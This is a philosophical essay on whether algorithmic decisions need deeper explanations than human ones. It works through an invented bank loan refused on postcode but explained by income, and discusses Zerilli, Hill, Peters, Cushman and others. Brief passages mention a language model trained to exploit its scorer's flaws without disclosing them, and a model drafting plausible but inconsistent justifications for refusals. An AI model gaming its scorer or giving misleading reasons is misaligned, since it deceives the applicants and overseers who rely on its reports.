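The judge in the grants case read the officials' emails and testimony, but nobody expected an account of what had happened in their brains. Officials, doctors and loan officers give their reasons in ordinary terms, and those reasons can be sincere but false. Some philosophers conclude that a machine doing the same job should only have to give reasons of the same kind. Others want a stricter standard for machines, or think a refused applicant needs a good justification more than an explanation of what caused the decision.

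### A postcode and an income

An invented case helps test these positions. A bank's model refuses a woman a loan because of her postcode, having learned that people in her district often default. It gives no weight to income, but the bank tells her only that her income is too low. This is a sound objection to the loan, because the instalments would take more than half of her income. A careful loan officer who knew nothing about her district would also have refused her.

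Suppose 100 people apply. The last column shows what would happen if the bank really decided by income.

| Home | Income | Applicants | The model's decision | Decision by income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her district | Too low | 40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Her district | Adequate | 5 | Refuse | Approve |
| Elsewhere | Too low | 5 | Approve | Refuse |
| Elsewhere | Adequate | 50 | Approve | Approve |

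The woman is in the first row. Her low income is a normative reason to refuse her, but it is not the motivating reason, because it did not cause the refusal, as Davidson's condition requires. The advice in the letter is also bad, because if she finds a better-paid job and reapplies, she will move to the second row, where the model still refuses everyone.

### The argument of 2019

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argued that automated decisions may face an unrealistically high standard because people overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

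1. Human decision-makers are opaque. They often don't know what caused their decisions, and nobody else can look inside them.
2. We still accept their reasons, stated in terms of what they believed and wanted, as a basis for judging their decisions. We don't ask for a causal account of their brains.
3. Machines that make such decisions are not much more opaque than people, if at all.
4. So reasons at the same level should be enough for machines.

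They warn that some proposals for regulating AI set a higher standard than is necessary or even helpful. They prefer explanations that resemble a person's reasons to ones that describe the "architectural innards" of a tool.

The main evidence for the first premise comes from experiments like those with stockings and swapped photographs. A 2022 study by Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner supports the suggestion that people overlook this opacity. The researchers argue that people have an illusion of understanding human decisions better than algorithmic ones, partly because people project their own way of deciding onto other humans more than onto algorithms. An applicant refused by a loan officer can imagine how she would have weighed the file, and may mistake this for knowing how the officer weighed it.

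However, someone who learns that she understands loan officers less well than she thought has as much reason to ask more of them as to ask less of machines.

The second premise also describes only the ordinary case. If an applicant suspects a loan officer of discriminating, a court does not have to take the officer's word. Lawyers can compare her decisions on similar files, read her notes and question her under oath. The Supreme Court likewise looked past the official reason for the census question. The standard for people is therefore closer to accepting a stated reason until there is cause to doubt it, then looking for what really led to the decision.

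Under that standard, someone can test the bank's letter by rerunning the model on the woman's application with a different postcode and the same income. The model approves her, which refutes the letter. The standard therefore yields more information about a model than about a loan officer, whose decisions nobody can rerun.

### The intentional stance

The 2019 argument relies on a theory by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. To predict a chess computer's move, an opponent could calculate the flow of electrons through its circuits (the physical stance) or work through its code (the design stance). It is much quicker to take the *intentional stance* and treat the computer as a rational agent that knows the rules, sees the board and wants to win. The opponent can then list the 20 or 30 legal moves, rank them, and expect one of the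 best few. In Dennett's view, if treating something as having beliefs and desires makes it much easier to predict, we can simply say that it has them.

Zerilli (2022) developed the argument further in *Explaining machine learning decisions*. He thinks an explanation is often good enough for judging a decision if it is brief and lets people predict what the system will do with other inputs. In one of his examples, a council bans tall buildings. The council could scan its members' brains before the vote, but residents would learn more from being told that it wanted to protect local recreational facilities and believed the ban was necessary to do so.

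Zerilli holds that an explanation has to name factors that were really at work, from which one could predict the same result if events were replayed. He requires a machine's explanations to be at least as accurate in this respect as people's. He expects supervised models, which learn from labelled examples, to meet this requirement, since they are probably less complex than brains and have no deceptive motives. That expectation is less safe for language models, because researchers have trained one to exploit flaws in its scorer without disclosing them.

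He does not claim that such an explanation makes a decision right, and someone who knows the subject still has to judge it. In a well-known test of LIME, a program distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The explanation "It believed that snow indicates a wolf" is short and accurate, and anyone who knows about wolves can see that the program had a bad reason.

The bank could write a letter like that. "Our system treats people in your district as likely to default" is brief, ordinary and true. So accepting explanations at the human level doesn't require accepting the letter about income, since the bank can describe its decision in terms of beliefs and desires and still name the wrong belief.

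The letter does surprisingly well if we only count correct predictions, since a rule based on income matches the model's decision for 90 of the 100 applicants. Zerilli describes a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, but whose explanation cites race, which is correlated with both. He calls the explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts the scores accurately. The bank could say the same about income, but its letter draws attention away from the postcode, while the explanation in Zerilli's example draws attention to race. Five of the income rule's ten mistaken predictions also concern applicants who can afford the loan and are refused because of where they live.

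Zerilli can reply that his test also covers inputs the system has never received. Changing only the woman's postcode would then show that the letter gives the wrong reason. This reply seems right, provided the test includes such cases and not only the bank's usual customers.

### Reasons to ask more of machines

Some critics of the 2019 argument think certain situations call for a deeper explanation of a machine than of a person. A malfunction is the clearest example. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. "The software believed the plane was about to stall" is a fair description from the intentional stance, but engineers needed to know about the sensor and the code.

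Zerilli accepts that design-level explanations can be necessary when a system malfunctions, when an explanation predicts badly, or when nobody understands a correlation. For example, a model might associate asthma with a higher chance of recovery in patients with pneumonia. Doctors could not judge a recommendation based on this correlation until they learned that hospitals treat patients with asthma more aggressively.

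He could add that a refused applicant wants to know whether the refusal was justified, not to repair the model, and that a simpler explanation may be enough for her purpose. But the two purposes can overlap. If she had been refused because the bank's software misread her postcode, the letter about her income would give nobody a reason to look for the fault.

Scanning council members' brains would also invade their privacy, even if it worked perfectly. Rerunning a scoring model intrudes on no one's thoughts, and if the bank has trade secrets, a court or regulator can do the checking. So someone could hold people and machines to the same standard in principle and still demand more information about machines, because one of the main objections to demanding it from people doesn't apply.

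### What the opacity hides

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the 2019 argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to want opaque AI to be more transparent. Hill does not dispute the first premise but rejects the second.

Hill objects that the hidden processes behind human decisions differ from those in machines. In people, he argues, they are fairly stable, similar from one person to another, and safe, at least in the sense that they won't lead anyone to destroy humanity. Those in machines change quickly and vary with the data, the design and the goal. His most dramatic example is an AI that carries out its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips, which no human decision-maker would choose to do. His argument doesn't depend on this example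 being realistic. He also argues that people discriminate in predictable ways, whereas AI can find new ways to discriminate and to conceal it.

Zerilli and colleagues compared compulsory software upgrades and maintenance with the continuing education that professionals must complete. Hill thinks this is a powerful reply if machines have only the prejudices that people have, but not if they develop new ones. He would apply the same standard to people. If new kinds of humans evolved as fast as AI, in as many environments and with as little concern for human welfare, he would not trust them with our decisions either.

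In the loan example, a regulator would know to check whether a lender treats some districts worse than others. The model might instead use an unfamiliar combination of data, such as the applicant's phone type and the hour she applied, that picks out mostly the same people. The letter about income could conceal either cause, but few people would think to look for the second.

The best answer to Hill is that human judgement is not very uniform either. Two loan officers can reach different decisions on the same file. A bank that replaces 500 officers with one model has only that model to examine, and can test it on thousands of invented applicants before lending any money. These tests would also be more likely to reveal a new form of discrimination than an explanation of each refusal would. Hill's argument gives regulators a good reason to examine a new model more thoroughly than a new employee,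 but it doesn't show that every refused applicant needs a more detailed letter.

### Living up to a stated reason

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, objects that people and machines are not equally opaque in every case. He accepts that people often misreport the causes of their past decisions. But someone who states a reason also takes on a commitment, and this can change what she does next.

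His example is a recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of work experience. If her later decisions don't fit this reason, her colleagues will call her inconsistent rather than conclude that experience matters to her only on some days. People learn to expect this criticism, so they tend to make later decisions that fit the reasons they have given. The recruiter's reason may therefore become true of her later decisions even if it was false of the first. Philosophers call this *mindshaping*.

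A tool such as LIME has no such effect on the model it describes. Suppose it reports that a model predicted reoffending from a person's age, when the model used ethnicity. The report will stay wrong until a programmer corrects it. Peters points out that letting the explanation control the model would often defeat the purpose of using a complex model, since the explanation alone would then be enough.

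He finds support in later experiments with swapped choices. People who had explained why they chose a face they had actually rejected tended to choose it when asked again. In a 2018 study by Strandberg and colleagues, false feedback about people's political answers changed their attitudes, and the change was still present a week later, especially in those who had given reasons.

These experiments show that people may stick to a choice they have defended, but not that the reason they gave guides their later choices about other things. For that further claim, Peters relies largely on the observation that accusations of inconsistency are fairly rare. They could be rare because inconsistency is hard to see. A refused applicant doesn't know what the loan officer decided about anyone else, so an officer who dislikes certain accents could work for years without hearing a complaint.

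Peters's modest claim that human reasons are sometimes more transparent than a machine's survives this objection. He thinks this is particularly so in medicine and the courts, where colleagues check one another's decisions. He knows of no experiment that has compared how well the two kinds of explanation predict behaviour. He also points out that an expert's intuitions may rest on reasons she once learned and has since forgotten. A doctor who can't say why she is worried about a patient may still be applying her training. He acknowledges that prejudices can become automatic in the same way.

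Suppose a loan officer, rather than a model, refused the woman because of her district but wrote that her income was too low. The next applicant has the same income but lives elsewhere. If the officer follows the reason she gave, she will refuse him too, and she will approve someone from the woman's district who earns enough. Income would be her motivating reason in those cases, though not in the woman's. The model would decide both cases the other way, because the bank's letters about income don't change how it decides.

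The bank can supply the missing commitment, because its managers can change the model or tell staff to overrule it. Peters compares one person with one AI system and doesn't consider people and AI systems working together. Language models differ somewhat from the tools he discusses, since a reason a model writes can influence the rest of its answer. But if the model handles the next applicant in a new conversation, nothing in that conversation requires it to follow what it wrote before.

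Peters worries that explanations in the form of human reasons will attract trust they don't deserve. People usually trust someone who gives a reason partly because they expect her to act on it in future. He would tell decision subjects that explanation systems don't regulate the models they explain, although he sees that this might also make people distrust accurate models.

### A use for rationalisation

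The psychologist Fiery Cushman gave a related defence of people who invent reasons for their actions. In *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020), he argued that behaviour comes partly from habits, instincts and social norms, which can contain useful information even though they don't work by reasoning. After acting, a person constructs the beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational, and often adopts them. Cushman calls the result a useful fiction. It is false about how the action came about, but it can make information hidden in a habit available for later reasoning.

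A loan officer might become wary of applications that arrive just before the end of the month, without knowing why. If she asks what could justify her wariness, she may guess that these applicants have run out of money and need the loan to pay bills. She can then check the guess against past loans and drop the habit if the guess was wrong.

In the same way, her unease about the woman's district could lead her to discover something useful, perhaps that a large employer there has closed. It could also lead her to a respectable excuse for a prejudice, and constructing either reason would feel much the same to her. Cushman's theory explains how a rationalisation can improve the thinking of the person who produces it, but the applicant gets no such benefit from being told that the fiction is what happened.

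### Justification instead of explanation

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, think that searching for motivating reasons is a mistake. They think tools such as LIME and SHAP generally can't reveal what led a model to its output, though that is their purpose. In their view, someone subject to a decision mainly needs normative reasons, which people can supply without examining the model's inner workings. In one of their examples, a patient called Tom is placed low in the queue for a kidney. He needs to know whether his place is morally defensible, given how much he and the others need a transplant and how likely each operation is to succeed.

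They support this with two examples about trust. People have relied on paracetamol for decades although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. But nobody would trust a rule for allocating organs that counted driving a red sports car against a patient, even though it would be easy to understand.

Normative reasons don't describe how a decision came about, so finding them afterwards isn't automatically a defect. Babic and colleagues compare the search for them to an appeal. An American appeals judge considers whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound. She doesn't investigate his real motives, even if she suspects that he favours the police because he used to be a prosecutor. In a footnote, Babic and colleagues make an exception for evidence that the trial judge took a bribe.

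The exception for bribery is hard to keep narrow. A judge who has taken a bribe can still write a flawless opinion, so the bribe must matter for some reason other than the quality of his arguments. A lender who rejects applicants because of their ethnicity and then cites their incomes is in a similar position. Babic and colleagues describe bribery as an extreme case, but discrimination is one of the main worries of rejected applicants.

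They give a better answer elsewhere in their paper, where they apply justification to patterns of decisions as well as single ones. In their example, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white patients. The rule may still be justified if the white patients really are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital has been missing signs of illness in Black patients.

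Under this approach, the woman's income justifies the bank's decision to refuse her. But no policy based on income could justify refusing the five people in her district who can afford the loan while lending to five people elsewhere who can't. Noticing this requires seeing more than her letter, and finding out what is wrong also requires asking what caused the pattern. So the approach is most convincing when it includes some of the explanation it was meant to replace.

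Some philosophers go further and argue that a justifiable system doesn't need to be transparent. On their view, if a loan officer checks the model's advice against reasons she can defend, and applies those reasons consistently, her decisions are fair whatever happens inside the model. This is plausible if she actually checks, in which case she would overrule the model for all ten people in the two middle rows.

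A busy officer might instead ask a language model to justify each refusal. The model could not cite income for the five people who earn enough, but it could mention that one of them has been in her job for only eight months, even though people elsewhere might have got loans after six months in theirs. Every letter would sound reasonable, and only someone who compared them would notice that the standard kept changing.

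Babic and colleagues are sceptical about automating justifications because they think people should do the moral reasoning. They also recognise that a justification can merely placate people, like an "opiate for the masses". They still argue for requiring one, partly because it makes a decision-maker commit to a claim that others can challenge. That helps the woman only if someone can find out whether the bank acts on the claim.

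### Checking the bank against its own policy

In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) use "justification" for the norms and values that guide a system's use, and explicitly exclude generated texts that rationalise single decisions. One of their examples is a system, planned for Austria's employment agency, that would have rated jobseekers' employability. A sample information sheet gives arguments for and against the claim that misclassification could harm people. Another lists the ethical principles behind the system, and Kolářová and Schmude suggest adding a sheet on whether the system meets these principles in practice.

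They think such information helps people decide whether to accept a decision, and how to contest it if they don't. A jobseeker might accept the purpose of the ratings and dispute only her own, or she might object to the whole scheme. They cite a project in which community members helped set the priorities of an algorithm that distributed donated food. Taking part made people more willing to accept decisions that sent a donation elsewhere.

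Kolářová and Schmude acknowledge that a justification can satisfy its readers while the system discriminates, so they want it paired with an explanation. For instance, the bank could publish a policy of refusing loans whose instalments exceed half of an applicant's income, to keep people out of debt. The woman would probably find this reasonable and assume the bank had applied it to her. If the bank also had to disclose that the postcode decided her case, she could see that it had not followed its own policy.

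They place the main responsibility for this checking on institutions rather than applicants. They warn that people may give up their rights when exercising them is too much trouble, as many do with cookie notices on websites.

The woman could also complain that nobody considered her income. She applied expecting the bank to look at her circumstances, but it looked only at where she lived. It would be little comfort to learn that her circumstances would have led to the same result. The letter makes this worse because it falsely assures her that the bank considered them.

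### Holding the bank to the letter

Her income could still become a reason that the bank has to respect in later cases, but only if the people in charge of lending adopted it as their standard, much as an institution can adopt a text that a machine wrote. They would then owe the same treatment to everyone in the same financial position. In the table, that means approving the five people in the second row and refusing the five in the third. The bank would have to change its model or overrule it in ten of every hundred applications.

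The woman could then rely on what the bank told her. If a new job brought the instalments below half of her income, the bank would have to lend to her or give another reason for refusing. If it refused her again because of her postcode, she could use its first letter as evidence against it.

If the bank keeps the old model and keeps sending the same letter, her income is still a good reason to refuse her, but it plays no part in the bank's decisions. A later change of policy would not change why the bank refused her the first time. If refusing people because of that postcode was unlawful, she might still have a claim, but she would find it hard to show that she would otherwise have got the loan. The five people in her district with adequate incomes could show that they would have got loans, if they ever found out about the postcode.
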